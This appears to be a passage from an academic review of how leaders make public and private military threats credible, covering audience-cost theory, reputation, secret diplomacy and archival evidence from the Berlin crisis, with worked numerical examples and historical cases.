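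Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, used data on militarised disputes to study which side prevailed. Their results strongly supported Fearon's model, and Gartzke and Lupu cite them as evidence that democratic leaders are less likely to back down. But Partell and Palmer also found that the states' relative strength tended to affect the outcome, whereas Fearon's model gives publicly known strength no direct effect once a crisis has begun. Weeks studied whether targets responded with force. After excluding personalist dictatorships, in which one man controls the security forces and appointments, she found no significant effect of the challenger's share of military capabilities. Both findings could be right, since a weak target may respond with force at first and give way later.

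Schultz offers a different reason to expect less resistance to democracies. In *Selective threats, effective threats* (2001), a chapter of his book on democracy and coercive diplomacy, he treats the opposition party as a second source of information. Its interests conflict with the government's, so its support for a threat is good evidence that the threat is genuine. Open political competition also makes it harder for the government to deceive an adversary. Democracies should therefore make fewer threats, and their targets should resist them less often.

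This explanation does not require voters to punish a leader for breaking his word, so a low rate of resistance to democratic threats could support either theory. A better test of the two would compare threats the opposition supported with threats it opposed, as Labour did at Suez.

Democracies also differ in how much their voters learn about foreign policy. Potter and Baum analysed 35 years of military disputes and found that a democracy's threats gain credibility only if the country has both a strong opposition and widespread, effective media. Otherwise voters may never hear of a blunder, and leaders can abandon their threats with little fear of punishment.

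Weeks tested her own account on disputes from 1946 to 1999. When she compared democracies with all other governments together, she found the usual democratic advantage. She then separated the autocracies by type and controlled for the balance of power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute. For a typical dispute over policy, she estimated the following chances that a target would respond with military action:

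| Government that starts the dispute | Chance of military resistance |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party state | About 27% |
| Monarchy in which the ruling family can remove the king | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist dictatorship | 48% |

The apparent democratic advantage came largely from personalist dictators and unstable governments, whose threats met much more resistance. Democracy scores did not explain the differences among autocracies. As Weeks argues, the result for single-party states is also a problem for Schultz's theory, because these states usually ban public opposition.

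The evidence that other autocracies match democracies is weaker. The 10-point gap between democracies and military regimes was not statistically significant, but stable military regimes are fairly rare, so the test could have missed a real difference. Targets might also resist personalist dictators' threats for reasons unrelated to audience costs. If these dictators need their armies at home to prevent a coup, war is riskier for them and their threats are less believable. Weeks considers this unlikely to explain her results, partly because such dictators are less sensitive to casualties.

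### What counts as a successful threat

Military resistance is a poor measure of whether a threat failed. A target can refuse a demand without moving troops, or mobilise its army before giving way. Some disputes involve no demand at all. If a democracy's patrol boat seized a foreign fishing vessel and the other government only protested, a researcher could count the incident as a democratic challenge that met no resistance, although neither government had threatened or conceded anything.

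Downes and Sechser found that the datasets behind the earlier findings contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. They instead used a dataset that Sechser had built for the purpose, *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), which collects threats meant to compel another state to do something rather than deter it from acting. In these data, democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other governments.

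This is a more direct test than Weeks's, because it measures whether targets complied with actual demands. It covers compellent threats, such as Kennedy's demand in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, but not deterrent threats, such as his warning that September against placing them there.

Democracies' threats could also be more credible even if they succeed no more often than dictatorships' threats, because a leader who expects adversaries to believe him can demand more. Suppose that a dictator demands a border post, an elected leader demands a whole province, and each succeeds 40% of the time. The elected leader's threats are probably more persuasive, since he obtains the larger concession just as often. Democracies also rarely have disputes over territory, which are especially likely to lead to war, so a fair comparison has to account for what each side wants.

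Moon and Souva (2016), in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, argue that audience costs should help only when governments are uncertain about each other's resolve, and not when a government cannot be trusted to keep an agreement later, for instance because it is growing stronger. A test that combines both kinds of dispute could miss an effect that exists in only one of them.

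### Estimating each country's audience costs

Researchers can also address the selection problem by estimating the punishments that leaders avoided as well as those they suffered. They specify a game, then calculate which audience costs would make the decisions in the historical record most likely. Kurizaki and Whang (2015) used this method in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* and found audience costs under various types of government, with larger ones in democracies. They estimated that these costs could be large enough to make leaders prefer war to a concession, especially in highly democratic states.

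Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco point out that Kurizaki and Whang assumed a straight-line relationship between audience costs and a country's democracy score, and used only data from 1919 to 1939. Under that assumption, two countries with the same score must have the same audience cost.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated a separate audience cost for each country, using monthly data on 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. Each month, a country in their model chooses peace, a crisis-level action such as a threat, or an attack. It incurs an audience cost if it de-escalates a dispute while its opponent does not. The estimates depend mainly on how often countries start disputes and how often they back down. The model allowed for leaders to benefit from backing down, but every estimate was a cost.

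Democracies had larger audience costs on average, but the correlation between countries' democracy scores and their audience costs was only 0.18. Countries' ranking by democracy therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in their ranking by audience cost, although imprecise estimates may have weakened the relationship. The correlation with the number of international rivals was stronger, at 0.32. Countries with more rivals tended to have smaller audience costs, perhaps because voters give leaders more freedom against a persistent enemy.

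The units don't translate directly into votes or approval, but they allow comparisons. Among countries that were not strongly autocratic, those with no rival and a directly elected leader averaged an audience cost of 17, and those with a rival averaged 14. Autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader, such as China, averaged 12, while those without them, such as Saudi Arabia, averaged 8. A free press was also associated with higher costs, as Slantchev's theory predicts. In countries with neither a rival nor a directly elected leader, the average was 17 with a free press and 11 without one. Personalist dictators had smaller audience costs than democratic leaders, which fits Weeks's account.

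Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also calculated what would happen if a country's audience costs increased. Counting each country in a pair separately, the country would back down less often in 78% of cases, and its opponent would back down more often in 75%. These figures support the idea that audience costs tie leaders' hands and help them to coerce others. But they come from changing a number in a fitted model, and that number includes any penalty for backing down first. Some of that penalty could come from foreign governments that stop believing the leader, rather than from his own citizens.

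### Equal success and the value of a public threat

Recent work, including the survey experiment by Takei and colleagues, has not re-established a clear advantage for democracies. Özdemir (2025) argues that dividing governments into democracies and autocracies is too coarse. His thesis treats anocracies, which combine features of both, as a separate group and considers how hostility between supporters of rival parties affects the credibility of each type of government.

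If democracies' threats are no more successful than autocracies', foreign governments have less reason to judge a threat by whether the country making it holds elections. Public threats could still be useful, though. Success rates could be equal because both kinds of leader face substantial audience costs, as Weeks believes many do, or because neither does. Democracies could even face larger costs without winning more often, since costs that rise faster can backfire, as Özyurt found.

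Gartzke and Lupu note that a statistical link between democracy and success in crises cannot show that audience costs produced it, and that whatever made a country democratic might also help it in crises. To find out whether publicity makes a threat more credible, researchers need to compare threats that citizens heard with threats they did not.

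## How a private threat can be credible

Citizens of a threatened country often hear public threats too, which gives their leader a reason to resist, because conceding would make him look weak at home. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) modelled a crisis in which both leaders have a domestic audience. He found that a private threat can be as effective as a fully credible public one, even though it is less credible.

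Fearon's model could not produce this result, because it has no private threats and assumes that one leader's escalation does not make conceding worse for the other. Kurizaki does not claim that private words prove resolve. Other researchers think such words sometimes can, because a leader who bluffs in private may still lose his reputation for honesty, damage his country's relationship with its adversary, or have his threat become public.

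### When the target has an audience

In a short game that captures the idea, a sender threatens a target publicly, privately or not at all. The target concedes or resists, and if it resists, the sender attacks or backs down. After a public threat, the sender suffers an audience cost if he backs down, and the target's leader suffers one if he concedes. The leader's cost is the political damage from visibly giving in to a threat, in addition to the loss of what he gives up. After a private threat, neither suffers an audience cost.

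In an invented example, the target loses 60 if it concedes, 80 if there is a war, and nothing if it resists a bluff. If q is the chance that the sender would attack, the target loses 80q on average by resisting. It therefore concedes to a private threat if q is above 60/80, or 0.75. If publicity adds 25 to the loss from conceding, the target would lose 85 by conceding, which is more than it would lose in a war. It then resists a public threat even if it is certain that the sender would attack.

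If publicity adds only 10, the target concedes to a public threat when q is above 70/80, or 0.875. Publicity can help the sender here, but only if it makes the threat more credible than a private one would need to be.

The sender's values can come from the earlier game about bluffing. The prize is worth 100 to him, and war is worth 20 if he is resolute and −30 if he is irresolute. Backing down in public costs him 50, so even an irresolute sender would fight after a public threat. In private he can back down for free. Irresolute senders therefore make private threats as readily as resolute ones do, and the target learns nothing about the sender's resolve from receiving one. The outcome depends on what the target believed beforehand:

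| Target's initial belief that the sender is resolute | Publicity adds 10 to the cost of conceding | Publicity adds 25 to the cost of conceding |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Private and public threats both succeed | A private threat succeeds, and a public one leads to war |
| 60% | Only a public threat succeeds | A private threat fails, and a public one leads to war |

With an initial belief of 80% and an added cost of 10, the two kinds of threat work equally well, although only the public one makes the target certain of an attack. This example illustrates Kurizaki's main result. With an added cost of 25, a public threat starts a war that leaves both sides worse off than a quiet concession would. Fearon's argument for public threats applies when the target is less convinced at the outset. With an initial belief of 60%, the target loses only 48 on average by resisting a private threat, so the sender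 can succeed only with a public one.

Resolute senders, like bluffers, can have good reasons to prefer secrecy, so a target can't assume that a sender who avoids publicity is bluffing. If a resolute sender thinks that publicity is equally likely to add 10 or 25, a public threat is worth 60 to him on average, because he has an even chance of winning 100 or fighting a war worth 20. A private threat to the more convinced target is worth 100. Trager similarly summarises Kurizaki's result as showing that a private threat does not raise the target's estimate of the chance that the sender will follow through, but does not reduce it to zero either.

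Secrecy helps a sender whom the target already takes seriously. The target learns from the private message what it must do to avoid an attack, and it can comply without public humiliation. But secrecy does nothing to convince a target that doubted the sender from the start.

A private threat's effect also depends on whether the secret will hold, and a more credible threat can survive a greater risk of leaks. *Untying Hands After Public Threats*, a conference paper, notes that complete secrecy is rare and examines why leaders make an existing threat more or less prominent. In the example, a target that is 80% sure of an attack expects to lose 64 by resisting and 60 by conceding in secret. If exposure would add 25 to the loss from conceding, a 16% chance of exposure removes the target's reason to concede. A target that is certain of an attack would tolerate up to an 80% chance of exposure.

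Two earlier cases show why a leader might prefer to concede in private. Nehru may have had less room to compromise once Indians could read his letters to China, and Kennedy agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey only if Moscow kept the deal secret.

### The Alaska boundary dispute

Kurizaki illustrates his argument with a dispute over the coast of southeastern Alaska. The Klondike gold rush of the late 1890s made the ports there valuable, and the United States and Canada disagreed about where the border ran. In January 1903 Britain, which still conducted Canada's foreign relations, agreed with the United States to put the question to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one Englishman, Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice. The Americans needed Alverstone's vote, because a tie would leave the border unsettled.

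That July President Theodore Roosevelt wrote to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Supreme Court justice who was visiting England. If the tribunal deadlocked, he said, he would ask Congress for authority to run the boundary where the United States claimed it, whatever Britain and Canada thought. He said Holmes could pass this on to Joseph Chamberlain, the British colonial secretary, privately and unofficially. In October Alverstone sided with the Americans on most of the line, and the tribunal ruled for them by four votes to two.

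A public ultimatum would have made it hard for British ministers to accept this result without appearing to abandon Canada under threat. Because Roosevelt's warning was private, they could present the award as a legal decision. The Canadian members refused to sign it, and many Canadians were furious with Britain. The award still caused political damage, but open submission to an American threat would probably have caused more. Canadian anger was also less dangerous to British ministers than it would have been to Canadian ones, because Canadians did not vote in British elections.

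Roosevelt may well have meant what he said. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Alaska Border Dispute*, he also wrote to his secretary of state, John Hay, that he was willing to go to war over the issue. The letter is better evidence of resolve than of a threat, because it did not go to the British. The message through Holmes did reach London, but it was not entirely separate from public politics, because Roosevelt was warning that he would take the dispute to Congress if private pressure failed. That would have committed him in front of American voters. He had also quietly sent extra troops to Alaska the year before, which gave the British evidence beyond his words.

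Britain might have given way without any threat. *Atlantic Allies and Pacific Rivals*, an essay on American relations with Britain and Japan, treats the dispute as one of several in which Britain accepted American dominance in the region, along with those over Venezuela's debts and canal rights in Panama. Lord Salisbury had written in 1902 that America was bound to forge ahead and that nothing could restore the equality between the two countries. Admiral John Fisher thought that a war with the United States would end in a humiliating defeat, but he wrote this after the award, so it is only indirect evidence of what ministers thought in 1903. Several historians have also judged the American claim stronger in law, in which case Alverstone may simply have voted on the merits.

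British weakness is compatible with much of Kurizaki's argument. If a target would lose 60 by conceding and 800 in a war, it should concede once it sees more than a 7.5% chance of an attack, so a private threat with very little credibility would be enough. But Britain's weakness also makes the dispute a poor test of how much secrecy contributed, since Britain had strong reasons to settle whatever form the threat took.

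### A reputation for honesty

Kurizaki explains how a private threat can work without conveying information, while Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, explains how one can convey some. She models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that face each other in repeated disputes with different stakes. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. States therefore have a reason to tell the truth even when no domestic audience hears the threat.

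The size of this incentive depends on how many disputes lie ahead. Suppose a bluff has a 40% chance of winning 100, for an expected gain of 40. If it fails, the bluffer loses the benefit of being believed in later disputes, worth 20 in each. With four disputes ahead, the expected loss is 60% of 80, or 48, which exceeds the expected gain, so honesty is the better choice. With three, the expected loss is 60% of 60, or 36, so bluffing is worthwhile.

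Honesty in Sartori's theory includes admitting that some things are not worth a fight. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, President Johnson explicitly distinguished American interests there from those in Berlin. As Trager relates Sartori's argument, an empty threat over Czechoslovakia could have given the United States a reputation for bluffing and made its position on Berlin less credible.

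This mechanism fails in a last dispute, because a reputation for honesty has no further use. It can also fail earlier. If both governments know that their fifth dispute will be the last, they expect dishonesty in it, so neither has a reputation to protect in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier dispute. Sartori's model avoids this problem because it has no final dispute. Real governments seldom know which dispute will be their last, but a leader often knows when he will leave office, and he may care more about winning now than about his successor's credibility.

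Voters could reduce that problem. Trager describes a model by Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith in which elections give leaders a further reason not to bluff. If a country's credibility depends on who leads it, citizens benefit from replacing a leader whom foreigners no longer believe. A private bluff can then hurt a leader politically, but only if citizens find out about it or at least see its effects.

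Privacy also limits the damage from a bluff because only the target knows that the sender made a threat and did not carry it out. The sender's reputation with other countries suffers only if the target tells them and they believe it. A sender may therefore be more honest with a rival it meets often than with one it may never face again. The damage also depends on the target knowing that the sender bluffed. If the target concedes, it never learns whether the sender would have attacked, and if the threat came through a deniable messenger, the sender can claim it never made the threat.

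There is statistical evidence that reputations of some kind matter. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) reports a close connection between a country's past actions and later disputes, even in circumstances unlike the original ones. But the study concerns a reputation for resolve. A country that backs down might attract challengers because it looks unwilling to fight, whether or not it had lied about its intentions. Sartori's theory requires specifically that governments believe a country less after catching it saying something false.

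Trager thinks the historical record supports a role for reputations of this kind. But in many of the cases he has studied, officials considering a threat worried more about what would happen if the other side believed them than if it caught them bluffing.

### When a threat endangers the relationship

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. It sent this answer through diplomatic channels, so there was no domestic audience. The wording was also so noncommittal that Germany could have ignored it later without much damage to its reputation.

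Nevertheless, the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, thought the reply had created a "new situation", and Trager finds that he was right. The Tsar, who had expected a promise of neutrality, was openly disturbed for days. Russia afterwards assumed that Germany would support Austria-Hungary. One Russian diplomat, Kartsov, wrote that his government gave up the idea of declaring war on Austria because Bismarck had warned that he would not let Austria be dealt a death blow.

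Trager argues that the threat was credible because both governments knew what Germany was risking. Germany had defeated France six years earlier, and a disappointed Russia might ally with France. Bismarck wrote in a circular that even a tacit threat could lead the Tsar into alliances that would harm both sides. A Germany that cared little about Austria would not have taken that chance, so Russia could infer from the reply that Germany did care, even though the words themselves were easy to send. Kartsov's account is good evidence that the message changed Russian beliefs. It is less certain that the message prevented a war, because Russia had made no explicit threat against Austria.

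In most models of a crisis, the target of a threat can only give in or stand firm. In Trager's model, it can also prepare for conflict by building weapons, mobilising troops or finding allies. Once prepared, the target may attack even if the threatener would have backed down. A low-resolve government that makes a false threat can therefore end up worse off than if it had stayed silent, even if it faces no audience costs.

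One of his numerical examples shows how much a target can learn:

1. The target begins by thinking that there is a 14% chance that the other government would fight over the issue if the target went ahead without preparing.
2. The other government knows that there is a 34% chance that the target is determined enough to answer a threat by preparing and going to war.
3. Governments for which war would be very costly decide not to take this risk, and only 46% make a threat.
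4. Every government that would really fight is among those 46%, so a threat raises the target's estimate from 14% to 31%, and silence lowers it to zero.
5. The target backs down after 66% of threats, and never without one.

More than two thirds of the threats in this example are still bluffs. The target often gives way anyway, because fighting a war unprepared would be extremely damaging and preparing for one is expensive. Private threats can therefore influence a target even when they are not very reliable.

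Credible private threats do not necessarily make a dispute safer. Trager reports that this kind of communication reduced the chance of war in his simulations. In the example, however, the threatener makes a threat 46% of the time and the target responds with war in 34% of those cases, so the risk of war is about 16%. If threats carried no information, the risk would be 14%, the chance that the threatener would fight an unprepared target. Threats reduce the risk of war only if the benefit of better information outweighs the danger that the target will respond with war, which is also what makes the threats believable.

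A threat is more informative if the target seems readier to fight. When Trager makes the target's costs of war lower on average, fewer governments are willing to threaten it, and a threat raises the target's estimate from 14% to 49%. When he makes those costs higher, more governments threaten it, and the estimate rises only to 26%. If the target seems too ready to concede, nearly every government has a reason to threaten it, and eventually threats carry no information.

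The mechanism also fails when relations are already so bad that a threat can do little further damage. If a target is already arming as fast as it can and has already joined the threatener's enemies, another threat cannot provoke those responses. A bluffer then takes no added risk, and the target has no more reason to believe him than in the standard cheap-talk model. Private threats may therefore be most informative between governments that still cooperate on something, or at least whose relations could still get worse.

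Too much danger can be as bad for communication as too little. A government that intends to fight may stay silent if it expects a threat to make the target prepare instead of concede. Trager gives Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor as an example. If Israel had threatened to bomb the reactor, Iraq would probably have strengthened its air defences and continued to build it. When resolved governments stay silent as unresolved ones do, a target cannot take silence as a sign of peaceful intentions. Some of the resulting wars are avoidable, because the target would have conceded if it had known that the government would fight.

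Plenty of evidence shows that threats provoke the responses in Trager's model. Austria threatened Russia during the Crimean War, and Russia later helped France and Sardinia to deprive Austria of its territory in northern Italy. After Kennedy and Khrushchev threatened each other over Berlin at their meeting in June 1961, Khrushchev approved most of a KGB plan to stir up trouble around the world and tie down American resources, and Kennedy began to take the idea of a nuclear first strike more seriously. In 1941 Japan found American demands credible and attacked Pearl Harbor. These cases show that a threat can harm the state that makes it, but not that the targets found the threats credible for that reason. The German reply of 1876 is better evidence of that.

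### Admitting that something matters less

Governments usually deal with each other on several issues, which gives them another way to make private statements informative. In Vienna in 1961, Kennedy told Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos." The two countries were still negotiating over Laos, and Kennedy was admitting that it mattered less to him than Berlin. By giving up the claim to be equally firm on every issue, he made his claim about Berlin easier to believe.

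Trager's model of two issues shows why such an admission can be honest. Peace is worth 50 to the threatener if the target concedes both issues. Each issue the threatener loses lowers that value by 35 if the issue is important to it and by 5 if not. War is worth 20 in every case. Each issue has a 60% chance of being important. If the threatener says that only one issue is important, the target concedes that one and keeps the other. If the threatener says that both are, the target concedes both 64% of the time and otherwise concedes neither.

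A threatener that cares about only one issue gets 45 by admitting it, because it loses only the unimportant issue. If it exaggerates, it has a 64% chance of getting 50 and a 36% chance of being refused and going to war, which is worth 20, for an average of about 39. It therefore tells the truth, and its message raises the target's belief that it would fight for the issue it names from 60% to certainty.

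A statement that both issues are important is less reliable, because a threatener that cares about neither will say the same thing. Such a threatener gets about 46 on average by claiming to care about both, compared with 45 by claiming to care about one. But these bluffers are fairly rare, so the target's estimate of the probability that the threatener would fight for both still rises from 36% to 69%. The messages are informative because exaggeration puts a valuable compromise at risk, even though no reputation is at stake and the two governments need never meet again.

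This works only if the threatener has something to concede. If the model has only one issue, the target learns nothing useful from a message that carries no penalty for the sender, because every threatener wants to appear firm. An admission about an issue also has little value if the target would have conceded both issues anyway, because the threatener then loses nothing by asking for everything.

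Even with a single issue, the size of a demand can reveal resolve. Trager (2013) explains in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* that a government that asks for more may get a larger concession, but is less likely to get a smaller one without fighting. In an invented example, a target has a 90% chance of giving up half a province if asked for half, and a 40% chance of giving up the whole province if asked for all of it. Half is worth 50 and the whole is worth 100. If the target refuses, an unresolved government backs down and gets nothing, while a resolved one fights a war worth 30. On average, the unresolved government does better by asking for half (45 versus 40), while the resolved one does better by asking for the whole (58 versus 48).

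The unresolved government averages 45 by asking for half and 40 by asking for the whole, so it does better with the smaller demand. The resolved government averages 48 by asking for half and 58 by asking for the whole. It prefers the larger demand because war is an acceptable alternative if the target refuses. A large demand is therefore a sign of resolve here, whether or not the public hears it. It would no longer be a sign of resolve if targets nearly always accepted large demands, because unresolved governments would then make them too. The target would also learn little from a large demand if a compromise were worthless to the unresolved government, which would then have nothing to lose by demanding everything.

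### The risk of exposure

A secret statement can also be credible if its exposure would hurt the speaker. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands behind Closed Doors*, studies this in the case of leaders who secretly reassure an enemy. Such reassurance has sometimes led to cooperation, and even peace, between longtime adversaries, although the enemy has no reason to believe it under theories that treat private diplomacy as cheap talk. Yarhi-Milo tries to explain how, why and when these assurances can be credible even when leaders give up little by making them.

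A leader who privately promises concessions to a hated enemy gives that enemy the means to embarrass him. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the promise will be exposed, and that he would then lose domestic support he values at 50. His expected loss is 10. He will accept that risk if he wants a settlement worth 40 to him, but not if he only wants to delay, which is worth 5. The enemy can therefore treat the promise as evidence that he wants a settlement, even if it never becomes public.

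The reasoning needs some changes before it applies to threats. Citizens may be outraged to discover that their leader has offered concessions to an enemy, but many would be pleased to learn that he had secretly threatened it. Exposure would hurt him mainly if they disliked threats of force or if he had already backed down. If he had backed down, the private threat becomes public after the fact, and he incurs the audience cost he had tried to avoid.

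The target has the sender's words and can choose whether to publish them. If it has called a bluff, it may want to publish the threat to humiliate the sender, whereas a target that has conceded would usually prefer to keep the exchange quiet. A sender who backs down therefore faces a greater danger of exposure than one who succeeds, which is what a commitment requires.

But a modest risk of exposure commits the sender only weakly. In the earlier game, a sender's audience cost for backing down in public was 50. If there is a 20% chance that the target will expose a private bluff, the expected audience cost of backing down is only 10. With a prize of 100, bluffing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a concession is above one in eleven. A sender who thinks exposure is almost certain expects nearly the full audience cost, but then the target must also expect its own concession to become public.

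Both governments may prefer silence even when one could gain from exposure. The Soviet Union did not publish Kennedy's 1962 promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, although this would have made its retreat from Cuba look less one-sided. A target might also keep quiet about an empty threat to avoid angering its own citizens or ending talks on other matters. In countries where the government controls the news, the people who could punish the leader may never learn that the threat was exposed abroad.

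Keeping a secret can be a burden. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) uses a formal model to show that states can reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative public narrative, because a hostile government that talks this way has to hide what it is doing, while a friendly one can act openly. This argument about reassurance does not transfer directly to private threats, since a government that makes one wants its target to know it is hostile. But it suggests that a government which threatens in private while sounding friendly in public may find the pretence harder to maintain the longer it lasts.

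A sender can avoid most of the risk of exposure by using a messenger he can disown. If a retired official or a businessman delivers the warning without a document, the target has little to publish, and the sender can say that his messenger misunderstood him. This also protects the target's leader, who can concede without any record of having received a threat. But using such a messenger removes much of the penalty for bluffing, because citizens at home are less likely to punish the sender and the target is less likely to distrust him in the next dispute. The target then has to rely on what it already knows about the sender, or on signs that the messenger really speaks for him.

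## Public words, private words and actions compared

Theorists have given reasons why both public and private threats can be credible. To learn which kind persuades more, researchers need records of what the receiving government thought at the time, which governments usually keep secret for decades. Katagiri and Min found such records in American archives on the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They concluded that the White House learned most from Soviet actions, less from Soviet officials' private statements, and least from their public statements. Audience-cost theory implies the opposite ranking of public and private statements.

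### Measuring Soviet resolve over Berlin

West Berlin lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany, and American, British and French troops reached it by routes that the Soviet Union could close. In late 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave. He withdrew that ultimatum the following spring but issued another when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August. On 27 October, according to the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine, Soviet and American tanks stood 100 yards apart at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing between the two halves of the city, until both governments agreed to pull back.

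Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 documents from these years. For private statements, they used 3,977 State Department documents, mostly secret telegrams in which American diplomats reported what Soviet officials had told them. For public statements, they used 10,715 translations by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a branch of the CIA that monitored foreign radio and press agencies. Another 3,726 papers from the Eisenhower and Kennedy White Houses recorded how American leaders interpreted these statements.

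They then read about 1,900 passages, roughly 5% of the total, and marked each one that showed a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. These included explicit and implicit threats of armed conflict or of cutting off Western access to the city. One Soviet broadcast in August 1961 warned that those who raised arms against the Soviet side would "be destroyed on their own territory". In a private conversation later that month, Khrushchev threatened war if Western troops used force to reach West Berlin after the Soviet Union and East Germany had signed a peace treaty. He added that it would be absurd for 200 million people to die for two million Berliners.

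The researchers trained a statistical model on these hand-marked passages to find which words tended to go with a threat, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the other passages contained one. They found hostile actions separately, by searching the *New York Times* for reports on Berlin. They counted 91, including the building of the wall, seven nuclear or missile tests and the shooting down of a plane.

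### What moved the White House

In an average week, about 2.5 White House documents expressed concern about Soviet resolve. Katagiri and Min estimated how much that number rose with each additional Soviet threat or hostile action. Because concern in one week tended to carry over into the next, the total effect of a threat or action was about 2.6 times its effect in the first week. Their April 2018 draft gives the following increases, counting only statements by high-ranking officials. A model that also accounts for American elections, other disputes between the two countries and the change of president gives the lower figure in each range, except for public statements, where it gives the higher one.

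| One additional signal | Increase in the same week | Increase in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private statement | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public statement | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

These effects are small: by these figures, it took five to eight private threats from senior Soviet officials, or about three hostile actions, to produce one additional White House document expressing worry. The estimates for public statements were too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. The published version reports the same ranking of the three kinds of signal.

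The evidence that private statements had some effect is stronger than the evidence that they had more effect than public ones. In the model with the additional controls, the estimate is 0.092 for a high-level private statement and 0.048 for a public one. But the 95% interval for the public estimate runs from about −0.08 to 0.18, which includes both zero and the private estimate, so a public threat from Khrushchev may have worried the White House as much as a private one. The interval for hostile actions also includes the private estimate.

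The gap is clearer in the model that counts statements from every source and leaves out the controls. But most of the public statements it counts were routine, and nobody would expect the White House to react to each one. The comparison is therefore more useful for understanding Soviet statements as a whole than for helping a leader choose how to deliver one important threat.

### Why public statements are noisy

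Katagiri and Min doubt two assumptions in most crisis models, that the other side notices a threat and that it recognizes the threat as one. Officials receive far more information than they can absorb, and much of it is noise, meaning false or irrelevant material that makes the intended signal harder to pick out. Of 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death, only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin, and only two of those focused solely on them. Over the same years, the broadcast service recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin.

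Public statements also have several audiences. A speech meant for a leader's own citizens will also reach allies and enemies, who may think he was speaking to them. In November 1969 President Nixon appealed to the "silent majority" of Americans to support his policy in Vietnam. The North Vietnamese also heard the speech and accused him of undermining the secret peace talks. A government that tries to satisfy all these audiences will say different things on different days, and an adversary can find support in those statements for whatever it already believes.

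A diplomat speaking in private has one listener and can say exactly what he means. In 2018, Min applied this argument to President Trump's threats against North Korea. He thought fears that Trump's tweets would commit the United States to war were exaggerated, because the tweets were one of several streams of public statements, and cabinet members such as the defence secretary, James Mattis, were taking a more measured line. He thought American deployments and military exercises with South Korea probably mattered more. Audience-cost theory treats a president's public statements as commitments because so many people hear them, but Min argued that this publicity also exposes them to contradiction by the rest of the government.

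To test the argument, the researchers compared how much the probability of a threat varied within each set of documents. Among senior officials' statements, the variance was 0.029 in public and 0.019 in private, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They took this as evidence that private messages were more focused. Private statements also seemed more threatening. Outside the most dangerous months of 1961, their average probability of a threat was 0.46, compared with 0.31 for public statements.

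But a narrow spread can also come from ambiguous statements. Suppose an official makes ten statements, five unmistakable threats and five harmless remarks. If the model rates the threats at 0.9 and the others at 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If a second official makes ten statements so ambiguous that the model rates them all at 0.5, the variance is zero. By this measure the second official is perfectly focused, but nobody could tell what he was threatening. The average private statement from Berlin scored close to 0.5, so some of the apparent focus may come from passages that the model could not classify confidently.

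A few of the private messages were hard for a human reader to classify too. In December 1963 Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, delivered an oral statement that his government did not intend to publish. He complained that American soldiers had thrown stones and bottles at East German border guards, and said the incident could have led to an armed clash. The model gave the passage a probability of 0.89. According to another cable, Khrushchev had told the West German ambassador he would soon sign a peace treaty that made the Western occupation of Berlin "quite impossible". The model gave this passage 0.71, although Khrushchev had also said that if the West did anything to risk war, he would take the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Both passages are hostile, and the second threatens the Western position in Berlin, but neither shows much willingness to start a war.

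### The nuclear alert of 1973

Katagiri and Min illustrate the danger of public signals with the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, agreed on a ceasefire with Soviet leaders in Moscow, but Israel soon broke it and encircled an Egyptian army. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that his country would impose the ceasefire alone if the United States would not help, and Soviet forces went on alert. Shortly before midnight on 24 October, the United States put its forces around the world on DEFCON 3, a heightened state of readiness that includes nuclear forces.

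The Americans intended the alert to show resolve, but it puzzled the Soviet leadership. Brezhnev had not meant to fight and had expected Washington to understand this despite his fierce language. Many of his colleagues concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Others did not realise how serious DEFCON 3 was. The Politburo would probably have mobilised more forces in reply if Brezhnev had not opposed it. According to Katagiri and Min's draft, only private communication settled the matter.

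Brezhnev sent his warning to Nixon in a private letter, which Dobrynin read to Kissinger over the telephone that evening, although the draft describes the warning as public. The threat helped to set off the alert. If Brezhnev never intended to act on it, the Americans misjudged private words as badly as the Soviets misjudged the alert. The alert was an action, and actions were the most influential kind of signal in the Berlin documents.

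The case is better evidence about the effect of domestic audiences. Soviet leaders knew that Nixon was in trouble at home, so they could attribute the alert to that rather than to the Middle East. In Fearon's theory, the domestic audience makes a public signal more convincing, but here it gave the Soviets a reason to ignore one.

### How far timing can show influence

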